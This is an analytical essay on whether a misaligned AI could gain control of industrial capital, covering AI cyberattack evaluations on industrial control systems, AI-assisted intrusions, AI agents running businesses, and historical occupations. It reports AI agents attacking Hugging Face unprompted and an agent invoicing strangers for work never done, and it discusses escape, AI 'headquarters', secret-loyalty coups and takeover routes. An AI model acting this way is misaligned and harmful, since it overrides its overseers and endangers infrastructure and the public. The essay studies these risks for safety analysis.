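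Healey also proposes secrecy as a fourth variable, because hackers differ in how much of it they want. The makers of Stuxnet worked hard to stay hidden, while the Chinese group Hafnium, which broke into more than 30,000 email servers, hardly seemed to care. Maschmeyer answers that secrecy is a condition of success and that the effort to maintain it causes the trade-offs. He adds that Hafnium began with a small, quiet operation and expanded only after a security company had detected it, and that Microsoft then repaired the flaws. Whether to count three variables or four is mostly a matter of labels. Hafnium is more useful as an example of why detection matters less to spies, who keep the files they have already stolen, than to hackers who want to control a machine, who lose it when its owner takes it back.

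Healey has a stronger case on scale. A single operation can reach many victims at once, as when Russian hackers gained access to 18,000 organisations through the software company SolarWinds and then exploited more than a hundred of them. Healey points out that NotPetya, the most damaging of the five Ukrainian operations, also spread to many victims. Maschmeyer replies that a larger scale brings a greater risk of losing control, and in an essay for the Modern War Institute he distinguishes an operation's impact from its value to whoever ordered it. This is a good answer for a government with particular aims and trading partners to consider, but it is less reassuring about an attacker that wants general disruption and does not mind where it falls. An AI trying to weaken human opposition might be such an attacker, but one that needed the victims' factories afterwards would have strong reason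 to avoid an attack like NotPetya.

Healey's objection that Maschmeyer judged each operation separately also has some merit, since many small attacks might add up. Maschmeyer sees little reason to think the attacks on Ukraine did. He thinks Russia's 2022 invasion suggests that years of subversion had failed. But those attacks were spread over four years, so the defenders had time to recover and learn after each one. They are weak evidence of what would happen if hackers attacked hundreds of grid companies in the same week, when repair crews from neighbouring companies could not help one another.

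The invasion also tested another of Healey's suggestions, that cyber attacks had looked weak because governments were holding back. With much more at stake, Sandworm attacked the Ukrainian grid again in 2022, and this time it failed completely. It had adapted its program from 2016 instead of writing a new one, and defenders found the program before it had any effect. A Russian attack on the satellite internet service Viasat, however, permanently disabled customers' equipment just as the invasion began. A senior Ukrainian official spoke of a "huge loss of communications", although a source in Ukraine told Maschmeyer that there was no evidence of any effect on military operations. The attack also cut off wind-farm operators across Europe from the software that monitors their turbines. Healey is right that determined attackers can do lasting damage at a moment of their choosing, but the failed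 grid attack supports Maschmeyer's view that determination does not make up for a lack of preparation.

They also disagree about technology. Healey expects the spread of poorly secured connected devices to put more heavy machinery within hackers' reach, and doubts that more than a few defenders will be able to afford AI tools as good as the attackers'. Maschmeyer thinks new technology may change the trade-offs but will not remove them, because hackers will still depend on someone else's systems. Both could be right. Preparing the Ukrainian attacks mostly involved studying unfamiliar systems and writing programs, which AI could plausibly speed up. But even faster hackers would still lose control of a substation when someone drove out to it and closed the switch.

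## What have AI systems shown they can do against infrastructure?

At least in the laboratory, AI systems can now do some of the work that took Sandworm's hackers months. The evidence comes from tests, from real intrusions in which people used AI, and from a case in which AI agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Tests are the easiest to interpret because researchers can see what the AI did, but the researchers also choose the target and usually leave out its defenders. Real intrusions involve defenders, though it is often unclear how much the AI contributed. Behaviour that nobody asked for is the most direct evidence of whether an AI would try to take over infrastructure, but there is very little of it to study.

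### Planning an attack

In October 2026 Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems, published a study of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on such systems. According to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026), the researchers gave each model information about possible targets and asked it to work out the steps needed to achieve a particular objective. They ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan.

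Three of the models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. Frenos also tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best American one succeeded in 5.2% of attempts and the best foreign one in 36.2%.

Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaker ones lacked the knowledge or sometimes refused to help. The difference matters because users can sometimes get around a refusal. The 36.2% is also more worrying than it looks, because nobody can recall model files that people have already downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers.

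Nobody carried out the plans, and a plan that looks complete can fail on a detail, as Sandworm's did in 2016. The models also received information about their targets that real hackers would have had to find. But Frenos guided the models with fairly simple software, and its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that better software might have raised the scores. Frenos sells security testing to the kind of company these results would alarm, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study with named models, but doesn't show that the results are wrong.

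### Carrying out attacks in simulations and laboratories

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has built two simulated networks to test whether AI models can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. One is a company's office network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The other, called Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and takes seven steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two networks, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It reports that each tenfold increase in the computing power used for an attempt improved performance by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

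In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed the office attack in three of ten attempts but never completed Cooling Tower. This failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version soon completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, and the office attack in six of ten.

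With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to over 60%. But an attacker who can try repeatedly may not need a high success rate. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that nobody notices the failures, and AISI's simulations had no active defenders to notice them. The networks were also small, AISI gave the models their initial access, and it did not penalise them for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

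The American consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on physical equipment in its isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, tried other approaches when blocked, and moved equipment within minutes. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, gives the same time for reaching the network and moving the equipment combined. Booz Allen sells security services, so it may benefit from such findings, and a laboratory lacks the operators who might notice equipment moving unexpectedly at a working site.

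The security company Forescout found a real controller harder to attack. Its researchers already had an attack that worked on one model of PLC, and in a test published around the beginning of September 2026 they used Claude to adapt it to a similar model. They succeeded, but a researcher had to steer Claude away from dead ends and supply technical information. The final stage took eight and a half hours of Claude's time, spread over several days, and cost $536. Once Claude had solved the main problem, it produced two working variations in 12 minutes. The researchers then tried to use this access to gain lasting control of the PLC, and one of Claude's attempts permanently broke it.

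Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the first part faster and more cheaply without AI. But the test used Claude 4.6 models, which were not the strongest available at the time, so it may understate what newer models can do with less help. The test also shows how much harder an unfamiliar physical device can be than a simulated network. An AI can restart a simulation after a mistake, but the mistake in this test left Forescout's controller broken.

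### People using AI in real intrusions

Five US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), warned in August 2026 that hackers were using AI-written tools against PLCs made by the German company Siemens. According to their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the hackers looked for poorly protected controllers in factories, energy companies, waterworks and other American facilities, and disguised their tools as ordinary monitoring software. They read data from controllers and altered some, which the agencies think may have been a test or preparation for a later attack.

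The agencies list equipment damage, interrupted production and safety incidents as possible consequences, but do not report that the campaign has caused any of them. They say that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write working tools of this kind. Greig (2026) points out in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that the advisory does not attribute the campaign to anyone. Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that the activity was the first half of an attack and that the second half would take little effort. He may be right about disruption, but the Ukrainian power cuts show that months can pass between reaching a control system and knowing how to use it.

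Hackers have also disrupted waterworks with no sign that they needed AI. Greig writes that about two weeks before the advisory, dozens of water utilities in at least twelve states had reported intrusions allegedly involving Iranian hackers. Forescout takes recent disruptions at American water facilities as evidence that attackers do not need sophisticated methods when owners leave controllers open to the internet. AI may add little to an attack on such a controller, because the attack is already easy. It would help more when the hard part is understanding the equipment.

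An intrusion at a Mexican water utility better shows what an AI can add. The AI recognised a valuable target that intruders without industrial experience might have missed, but it did not get them into it. The industrial security company Dragos investigated the intrusion, and its founder, Robert M. Lee, draws on the case in Dragos' *frontier ai in ot defense*. According to TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks*, the intruders were using Claude to explore the utility's network when it identified a server for supervising industrial processes, although nobody had told it to look for industrial systems. Claude recommended the server as a priority target and directed two rounds of attempts to get in, all of which failed. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had breached the industrial network.

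Cases like these are a biased sample, since investigators can describe only the intrusions that someone noticed, which leaves out any hacker who used AI well enough to stay hidden. They are also weak evidence of what an AI would do by itself, because people began each intrusion and decided what to do with the results.

### When nobody gave the order

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to, and OpenAI took about a week to find out, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

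This incident is stronger evidence about what AI systems might attempt than any test in which researchers ask for an attack. It shows that capable agents can attack an outside organisation to pursue a goal their developer gave them, and that a leading developer can fail to notice for days. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a model got from the edge of a network to its industrial controls in minutes, so a week's delay in noticing could matter a great deal. But the agents entered computer systems, their most familiar environment, and were trying to do well on a test. The incident does not show that they sought access to industrial equipment or could have used it.

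Forescout sees a more immediate risk that an agent with permission to work on a physical system could damage it by mistake. Forescout's own researchers had authorised every step that led to the broken controller. An AI can put a plant out of action without hostile aims, and investigators might struggle to tell an accident from sabotage.

### Does AI loosen the limits on human hackers?

In Maschmeyer's trilemma, hackers must trade speed, intensity and control against one another because subverting someone else's system takes so much effort. If AI reduces that effort, hackers could improve on all three, though a trade-off would remain. But there is much better evidence that AI improves speed than that it improves control.

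AISI tracks the growth of AI hacking ability by the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. Two later models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than both trends predicted. AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, were too easy to measure these models properly.

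Preparation is therefore getting faster, though a 12-hour task is still much shorter than the nineteen months Sandworm spent preparing its first power cut. Booz Allen's 16 minutes is not directly comparable, because the models began inside an undefended laboratory network. Some delays also do not depend on skill. If Sandworm had spent six of its nineteen months waiting for an employee to open an email or for a politically useful moment, and AI did the other thirteen months' work ten times faster, the whole operation would still take more than seven months. An AI that chose its own moment might wait less, but it would still have to wait for the employee to open the email.

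Intensity depends partly on the number of targets, which AI could greatly increase. At Forescout's price, adapting an attack to a thousand different models of controller would cost about $536,000, which is little for a government or a large criminal group. But if each adaptation also took three days of an expert's time, the work would occupy one person for more than thirteen years. The need for expert help is therefore the main obstacle, and Forescout expects AI to need less and less of it. If AI needed none, an attacker could prepare attacks on hundreds of companies at once, a scale the Ukrainian operations never tested.

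The severity of the damage at each target depends more on understanding the machinery. The security company Kaspersky reviewed roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations from the second quarter of 2026, and only a handful reached the machinery. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), those few differed mainly in whether the attacker understood the equipment well enough to break it. One attacker with that understanding destroyed the refrigeration compressors at an Israeli food producer, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. AI models are trained on a great deal of engineering text, so they could plausibly give less knowledgeable hackers some of this understanding. The laboratory results suggest this, but the published cases do not yet include a large attack whose severity clearly came from AI.

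The evidence that AI improves control is weak. Control includes staying hidden, and neither AISI's simulations nor Frenos's written plans tested whether AI could do that while people were watching. Thomas told Sabin that an AI has no trouble being patient, and Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin said that AI agents can already explore a network without necessarily setting off alerts. Both claims are plausible, and patience would help an intruder hold on to a plant. But although AI can reduce the labour of attacking a thousand companies, just as many people might catch it.

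Control also means getting the intended effect, and the only published attempt covered here to turn access into lasting command of a real controller broke the controller. Stronger models will probably make fewer such mistakes, but they would need to make very few to run a plant. An attacker can fail seven times out of ten and still succeed, while a plant operator has to avoid serious errors every hour. An AI with a 99.9% chance of avoiding a serious error in any given hour would have only a 49% chance of avoiding one for a 30-day month.

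None of these tests or intrusions involved running a plant productively against its owner's wishes. To test whether an AI could do this, researchers could give it several months of hidden access to a simulated factory with late deliveries, worn parts and staff who ask questions. They would measure how much the factory produced and how much of that output the AI diverted before anyone noticed.

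## Could an AI gain capital through money, contracts and delegated authority?

An AI can gain the use of a factory without hacking into it. It could earn money and buy or rent the factory, pay people to act for it, work through a company or a human ally, or run the factory for owners who like the results. Staff who believe they work for the rightful owner won't be looking for an intruder, so these methods avoid the hacker's main problem, which is being discovered. But they work only while other people honour the AI's money, contracts and authority.

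### Karnofsky's headquarters

Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay, which estimated that one developer could run hundreds of millions of AI workers, also describes what they might do if they cooperated against humanity, which he assumes for the sake of argument. Because people could find and switch off the servers they run on, the AIs would want an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories. They might pay for it by trading or inventing things and put it in the name of human allies. Alternatively, they could stay on their developer's computers and fake the signs of ordinary work. If the headquarters lasted, the AIs could buy more computers, build more factories and recruit more people, until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

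Karnofsky thinks keeping AI scarce would not remove the danger, because a single escaped AI could rent a few servers through an ally, earn enough to rent more, and repeat the process. To outsiders, it might look like a small trading firm.

All this requires AI workers to earn well above their running costs, and competition makes that harder. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists one of the strongest models on sale at $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and $40 per million written. An escaped copy offering the same work would have to compete with those prices while paying for its own computers, so it would keep little of its income. It could keep much more if it were more capable than anything on the market or ran on stolen computing power.

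### How much can AI earn?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best measure of whether AI can do paid work. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as architecture and game development. On average, the projects took people 28.9 hours and cost $633, or about $22 an hour. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the human's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026 Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

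That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, but the index doesn't measure whether an AI could get the job in the first place. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require dealing with people, doing physical labour, or waiting to see whether the work succeeded. An AI freelancer that failed on six jobs in ten would also lose clients quickly, unless it could tell which jobs to turn down. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

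When AI agents have also had to find customers, they have mostly lost money. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by letting it run businesses, lists some of the latest in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, including a Santa-themed business that lost $177 on four sales. In the test, which Faisal (2026) describes in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, three leading models each started five businesses, with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card for each business. After 77 hours, the fifteen businesses had made twelve sales, taken in $826 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of computing. Fable 5.2 made eleven of the sales. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business.

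Three days is a very short time to judge a new business, and most human founders would probably have lost money too. AI gets more time in simulations and does better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra ends a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average of about $15,500. But Mona, an AI built on Google's Gemini, has managed a Stockholm café with real customers for more than six months. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the AI often costs at least as much as the day's takings.

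The most successful of these trials had friendly customers and a lot of help. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a shop in the company's offices. Better tools and a requirement to check prices and delivery times largely ended its loss-making weeks. People still approved its purchases, stocked its shelves and rescued it from bad decisions. One employee convinced it that a colleague had been elected chief executive of the business, and the staff running the experiment had to take back control. An AI with real wealth would attract more determined swindlers.

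These systems seem better at obtaining goods, services and staff than at making a profit. Mona began with $21,000, and Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it arranged electricity and internet service, obtained permits for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff. In about its first month it spent over $16,000, including on 3,000 rubber gloves, and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. In San Francisco, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, another agent, Luna, received $100,000 and a three-year lease, then interviewed and hired its own workers. An AI with money from another source could obtain supplies, services and workers in the same way without ever making a profit.

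### What could stolen money buy?

A bank balance is a bank's promise to pay, and the bank can refuse. In February 2016, hackers used the payment system of Bangladesh's central bank to order transfers of $951 million from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed stopped most of the orders, but $101 million went through. A bank in Sri Lanka returned $20 million, and Bangladesh later recovered about $15 million of the $81 million that had gone to the Philippines. The thieves kept roughly $66 million, or 7% of what they had tried to take.

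Legal ownership does not prevent a freeze. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion in reserves that Russia's central bank owned and had believed it could spend. An AI with an account in a front company's name would be in a much weaker position than Russia.

Claims can also be worthless from the start. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven AI agents $300 each and telling them to make as much money as possible. One agent, after email providers blocked it for sending too many messages, invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. All the invoices were soon void, and the seven agents earned nothing in 72 hours.

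Cryptocurrency is harder to take back, because most kinds have no issuer who can cancel a transfer. In the largest known theft, on 21 February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit. They had altered the software that Bybit used to approve transfers, so its staff approved the theft thinking it was a routine transfer. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that exchanges and other firms had frozen about 4% of the money, that investigators could still trace 69%, and that they had lost track of 28%.

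By that count the thieves still controlled 96% of the money, far more than the Bangladesh hackers kept, but it is less clear how much they could spend. The 28% that investigators could no longer trace was worth roughly $400 million, which would buy about 13,000 robots at Binder's price of $30,000 each. The thieves could still use some of the 69% that remained traceable, since some brokers will exchange marked coins at a discount, but a large manufacturer would probably refuse it. Even the entire $1.5 billion would pay for less than a tenth of an advanced chip factory, which can cost over $20 billion. North Korea also had advantages that an AI might lack, including agents abroad, experienced money launderers and a territory where foreign police cannot make arrests.

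Stolen cryptocurrency is most useful for buying things that a seller can deliver quickly and without asking many questions, such as rented computing power or a few months of someone's work. A factory takes years to build, and the builders, equipment suppliers and power company could stop work at any point if the money turned out to be stolen.

### Is a legal title stronger than a hacked login?

Unlike someone who commands machines through a hacked login, an owner has a right to them and can call on police and courts to enforce it. The table gives rough estimates of how long different kinds of control over a factory would last once somebody objected.

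| Kind of control | What it gives | Who can end it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked login | Commands to machines | The owner's technicians | Minutes to days |
| Lease | Use of the site on agreed terms | The landlord, through a court | Weeks to months |
| Delegated authority | Commands to machines and staff | The owner | At once on paper, slower if nobody else can run the plant |
| Ownership through a company | The output, and help from the police | Courts and governments | Months to years, or days in an emergency |

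Ownership is the strongest of these against anyone but a government. A company with valid title to a steel mill does not lose it merely because an AI is found to be giving the orders. To seize the mill, the authorities would have to show fraud, money laundering or some other offence, or pass a new law. Meanwhile, suppliers would keep delivering because they were being paid. But owning a mill, unlike hacking into one, means appearing in land registers, tax records and permit applications.

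An AI cannot legally own the mill, because the law treats the AI as property. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that some American company law would let software control a company with no human members, though other lawyers dispute this. A bank will usually ask which people own the company, so the AI would need an ally like those in Karnofsky's scenario, who would then be the legal owner. If the ally decided to keep the mill, the AI could not sue. It could try to control the ally by withholding passwords or by blackmail, but the ally might go to the police.

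The AI-run shops have the same arrangement. Luna's two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, according to Fortune (2026). Luna could still dismiss one who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, although *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. Luna has authority over the shop only for as long as Andon Labs allows it.

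### Would people hand over control?

*Takeover Not Required*, a 2025 essay, argues that owners will want AI to keep the authority they have given it. It appeared in a series in which individual authors give their own opinions, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants developers to stop before they build AI far more capable than people. The essay predicts that people will put AI in charge of power grids, finance and other essential systems because it does the work better. People will then come to see each improvement as normal, and going back will become harder. If AI doubled the number of lives a hospital saved each week, for example, removing it would mean letting patients die. The essay predicts that by the time an AI is dangerous, it will already be running much of the economy.

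The essay illustrates the pressure with two investment firms that have equally good trading AIs. One firm studies each recommendation before acting on it. The other follows them all blindly, makes many more trades and earns far more. The example assumes that the AI reliably beats human traders. If it doesn't, trading quickly can ruin a firm. In August 2012 faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes, and a rival soon absorbed the firm. Competition pushes firms to drop human checks only where the checks lose them more money than the mistakes would. In a chemical plant, where a mistake can kill people, firms will probably keep the checks for longer than in share trading.

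The essay also argues that people could not realistically switch off an AI on which they depended. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off the nation's electricity for two minutes in tribute, but dropped the idea after protests about the cost and danger. But an owner who distrusts one AI could switch to another. The essay points out that AI is making it cheaper for firms to change software, which should also make it cheaper to replace a suspect model. When the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, customers could use other models until the two returned on 1 July. Switching would help much less if every good model had the same fault, or if the models cooperated, as Karnofsky assumes.

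Industrial companies have delegated the most control to narrow systems that each run one process. In 2016 Google's AI recommended settings for cooling its data centres, and human operators decided whether to use them. By 2018 a later version changed the settings itself, though operators could take back control at any time. In early 2022 software from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days without human intervention, and the plant later adopted it permanently. Amazon uses an AI model to direct the movements of its warehouse robots, which numbered a million by mid-2025. None of these systems chooses what the business makes or buys.

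General-purpose agents could make such choices, but few factories let them. Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, cites a survey in which 75% of industrial agents built on large AI models had got as far as tests in a laboratory or a realistic setting (levels 4 to 6 on a nine-level readiness scale). Only 9.1% came with evidence of deployment, and most helped users, monitored equipment or adjusted processes. Factory safety standards are one obstacle, because they assume that engineers can analyse everything a control program might do, which nobody can do for a large AI model. China nonetheless aims to have 1,000 industrial agents by 2027. Zhang warns that if factories come to rely on a few providers' models, much of the world's industrial coordination will pass through those providers. One flawed or hostile model could then have authority in thousands of plants without breaking into any of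 them.

### Losing control of the economy without a takeover

An AI that runs a plant for its owners still has no claim on what the plant makes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how people might lose control of the output anyway, even if no AI planned it. They argue that economies serve people fairly well because they need people. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, whose spending guides what firms produce. If AI did the work, that money would go elsewhere, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to those that did not, and states that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to listen to citizens.

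In the milder outcome, people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make more and more of the decisions about investment and suppliers, and an AI could use that delegated authority to gain capital. Suppose an AI did the purchasing for firms that spent $100 billion a year. By steering 1.5% of that to companies it favoured, it could match the $1.5 billion Bybit theft every year. The payments would have proper invoices, so banks would have no stolen funds to freeze.

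The argument is weaker on whether the process would continue to the end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such accounts assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. AI development needs working power grids, courts and chip suppliers, so a society with failing institutions might not be able to sustain it. Owners also keep their legal rights throughout, and could vote or sue to regain control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI-rich companies would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which is plausible, since rich companies already do this.

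### Capturing a state

Governments can cancel almost any claim to property, so they are both the main threat to an AI's wealth and the most valuable thing it could capture. American governments own most of the roughly $25 trillion of structures that don't belong to households or businesses. They also command the army, collect taxes and decide whose ownership the courts will enforce.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove one of the main protections against coups, which is that anyone trying to seize a state needs thousands of people to obey. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers held back, and lawmakers voted the decree down within three hours. AI systems doing the work of soldiers and officials might not hold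 back. A head of state could use systems openly loyal to him, or a developer could build systems with a secret loyalty that activates later. A small group might also keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan the coup or design weapons.

The paper is about human plotters, but an AI with aims of its own would be in much the same position as an AI with a secret loyalty. It would already be inside the army or the ministries, with authority people had given it. This route depends on governments first replacing a large share of their soldiers and officials with AI, and on the replacements sharing a flaw that nobody finds. A government that used several independently built systems, and kept human units able to resist them, would be much harder to capture. If a coup succeeded, foreign governments could freeze the country's money abroad, as they froze Russia's, but its power stations and factories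 would be under the new regime's law.

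## Would captured industry keep working for its captor?

Anyone who takes over an industry must either get the existing workers to carry on or manage without them. Armies have often tried to keep the workers on, and historians can estimate how much they gained. Nobody has yet run an industry without workers, so the evidence on that option consists of forecasts, thought experiments and a few facts about how long machines last unattended.

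### Five occupations

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Liberman compared five twentieth-century occupations of industrial societies to see whether ruling the territory brought in more than it cost. He left out the cost of the war, sanctions by other countries and any military advantage from holding the land. He accepted that conquest usually loses money when the costs include the fighting and rival states' responses.

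| Occupation | Did it pay, according to Liberman? | What affected the result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany in Belgium and Luxembourg, 1914–18 | No | Foreign relief fed the Belgians, who could refuse to work |
| France and Belgium in the Ruhr and Rhineland, 1923–24 | Not at first | Workers refused to cooperate until the German government stopped paying them to |
| Japan in its empire, 1910–45 | Yes | Japan had decades to build up industry there |
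| Germany in Western Europe, 1940–44 | Yes | Threats and collaboration kept production going |
| The Soviet Union in Eastern Europe, 1945–89 | Yes, though critics disagree | Early gains from East Germany, later subsidies to the region |

Liberman also compared the share of output an occupier took from a captured economy with the share it took from its own. If a government devotes 60% of its own country's output to a war and gets 30% of a conquered country's, each unit of conquered output contributes half as much to the war as a unit of domestic output. He concluded that it would be conservative to value a vassal at half as much as a committed ally.

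Liberman's explanation is that ruthless occupiers can suppress resistance, and that industry makes this easier. Most people in an industrial society don't grow their own food, so whoever controls the rations can starve those who refuse to work. Modern communications and transport also help the police find and punish those who resist. He attributes the failure in Belgium to a lack of ruthlessness. Germany deported tens of thousands of Belgian workers in 1916 but stopped within months, after protests abroad, and it let an American-led commission keep importing food.

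### How Germany exploited France

Under the armistice of June 1940, France had to pay for the German occupation. The Germans charged 400 million francs a day, far more than the occupation cost them, and could spend the surplus on French goods. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) puts the payments at 19.5% of French output in 1940, when the occupation lasted only half the year, about 37% in both 1941 and 1942, and 55.5% in 1943. In total, France paid 111% of its 1939 output, or a little over a quarter of that output for each year of occupation. These figures leave out what the Germans seized without payment. Official output also missed a large black market, so the true shares were probably somewhat lower.

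Vichy raised the money through taxes, borrowing and newly created francs, in roughly equal parts. The French central bank credited it to a German account, which the Germans used to place orders with French firms at an exchange rate that made French goods cheap. A French manufacturer therefore received an order, delivered the goods and got paid. Arnoult, a senior finance official, later wrote that the Germans had always paid properly, but "with the money that they stole from us". Occhino and colleagues think Vichy cooperated because most of the French political class saw collaboration as a lesser evil than violent seizure. This cooperation kept the cost of extraction low, because the Germans could leave most of the work to French managers and officials.

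Later research has tended to raise estimates of Germany's gains. Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War* reports that foreign funds covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs, and that half of the French workforce was working for the German war effort by 1943. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output. Denmark, also an advanced economy, delivered only about a tenth. Scherner and White attribute the difference to politics. Even where Germany took the most, its control was never complete. Dutch farmers hid production equal to 20 to 25% of the country's agricultural output.

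Exploitation on this scale weakened the French economy. Output shrank throughout the occupation, which Liberman attributes to a shortage of raw materials and not to resistance. The Germans made the shortage worse. *Currying Maximum Favor*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that they cut off 40% of France's coal and commandeered 92% of its oil, and that they also conscripted 649,000 civilians to work in German factories. A government fighting for its survival may accept such a decline for four years, but an AI that needed captured plants to last until it had replaced them would have to take less or secure the raw materials too.

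### Resistance in the Ruhr

In January 1923, after Germany fell behind on its First World War reparations, France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, the centre of German coal and steel production. They sent six divisions, officially to protect a mission of engineers, as TheCollector's *French & Belgian Occupation of the Ruhr* recounts. The German government told miners, railway workers and officials not to cooperate, and paid their wages while they refused. The occupiers brought in their own railway workers and expelled more than 100,000 people, but for months they got less coal than Germany had been delivering before the occupation.

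Germany had been printing money to pay the resisters' wages, which helped to destroy its currency. In September, when the country could no longer fund the resistance, a new government ended it. By the end of November the mine owners had agreed to deliver coal to the occupiers.

In both Belgium and the Ruhr, workers could refuse to work because somebody outside the occupier's control supported them. The soldiers holding the mines could not dig much coal themselves. The French workers of 1940 had no such support, because their own government was collecting the money for the Germans.

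Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, doubts that Liberman's cases are typical. A study of occupations can include only successful conquests, and a population that gives up easily in war may also give up easily under occupation. Germany exploited France profitably but might have found Britain much harder to exploit. Danchev, in *Vassals can be good for you*, was also sceptical, asking whether conquest was profitable in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra.

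Soviet control of Eastern Europe is the only case after 1945, and the weakest. Brooks cites an estimate that the Soviet empire cost up to 3% of Soviet output in 1980, nearly two-thirds of it for Eastern Europe. In 1988 a report that subsidies to Eastern Europe were $17 billion a year shocked even the Soviet premier. Liberman replies that the East European countries spent more than that on their armies, which served Soviet purposes. Brooks doubts that these armies were loyal enough to be worth the money.

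### Is modern industry harder to exploit?

Brooks also argues that advanced economies have become less rewarding to capture, even if nobody resists. Invading one country used to give a conqueror most of the factories needed to make a car. Now the engine may come from one country, the body panels from a second and the transmission from a third. A conqueror who captures the transmission factory must build the other plants, convert existing ones or buy the parts from firms that may refuse to sell. The factory's foreign customers will look for another supplier because they expect war damage, sanctions or confiscation.

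More of an economy's value also now lies in what people know. Machines are much less useful without the workers trained to run and service them. Investors stop funding new products in a country whose ruler might confiscate the profits. An overseer can see whether a labourer is digging, but can't easily tell whether an engineer is thinking about a problem. Liberman replied to an earlier version of this argument that computers and cameras help the police more than they help dissidents.

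Brooks reasoned mostly from economic theory, but later events fit parts of his argument. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker with a Chinese owner. Nexperia made many of its silicon wafers in Europe but finished about 70% of its chips in China. China blocked exports of those chips, and within weeks car makers in Europe and North America were running short of cheap chips.

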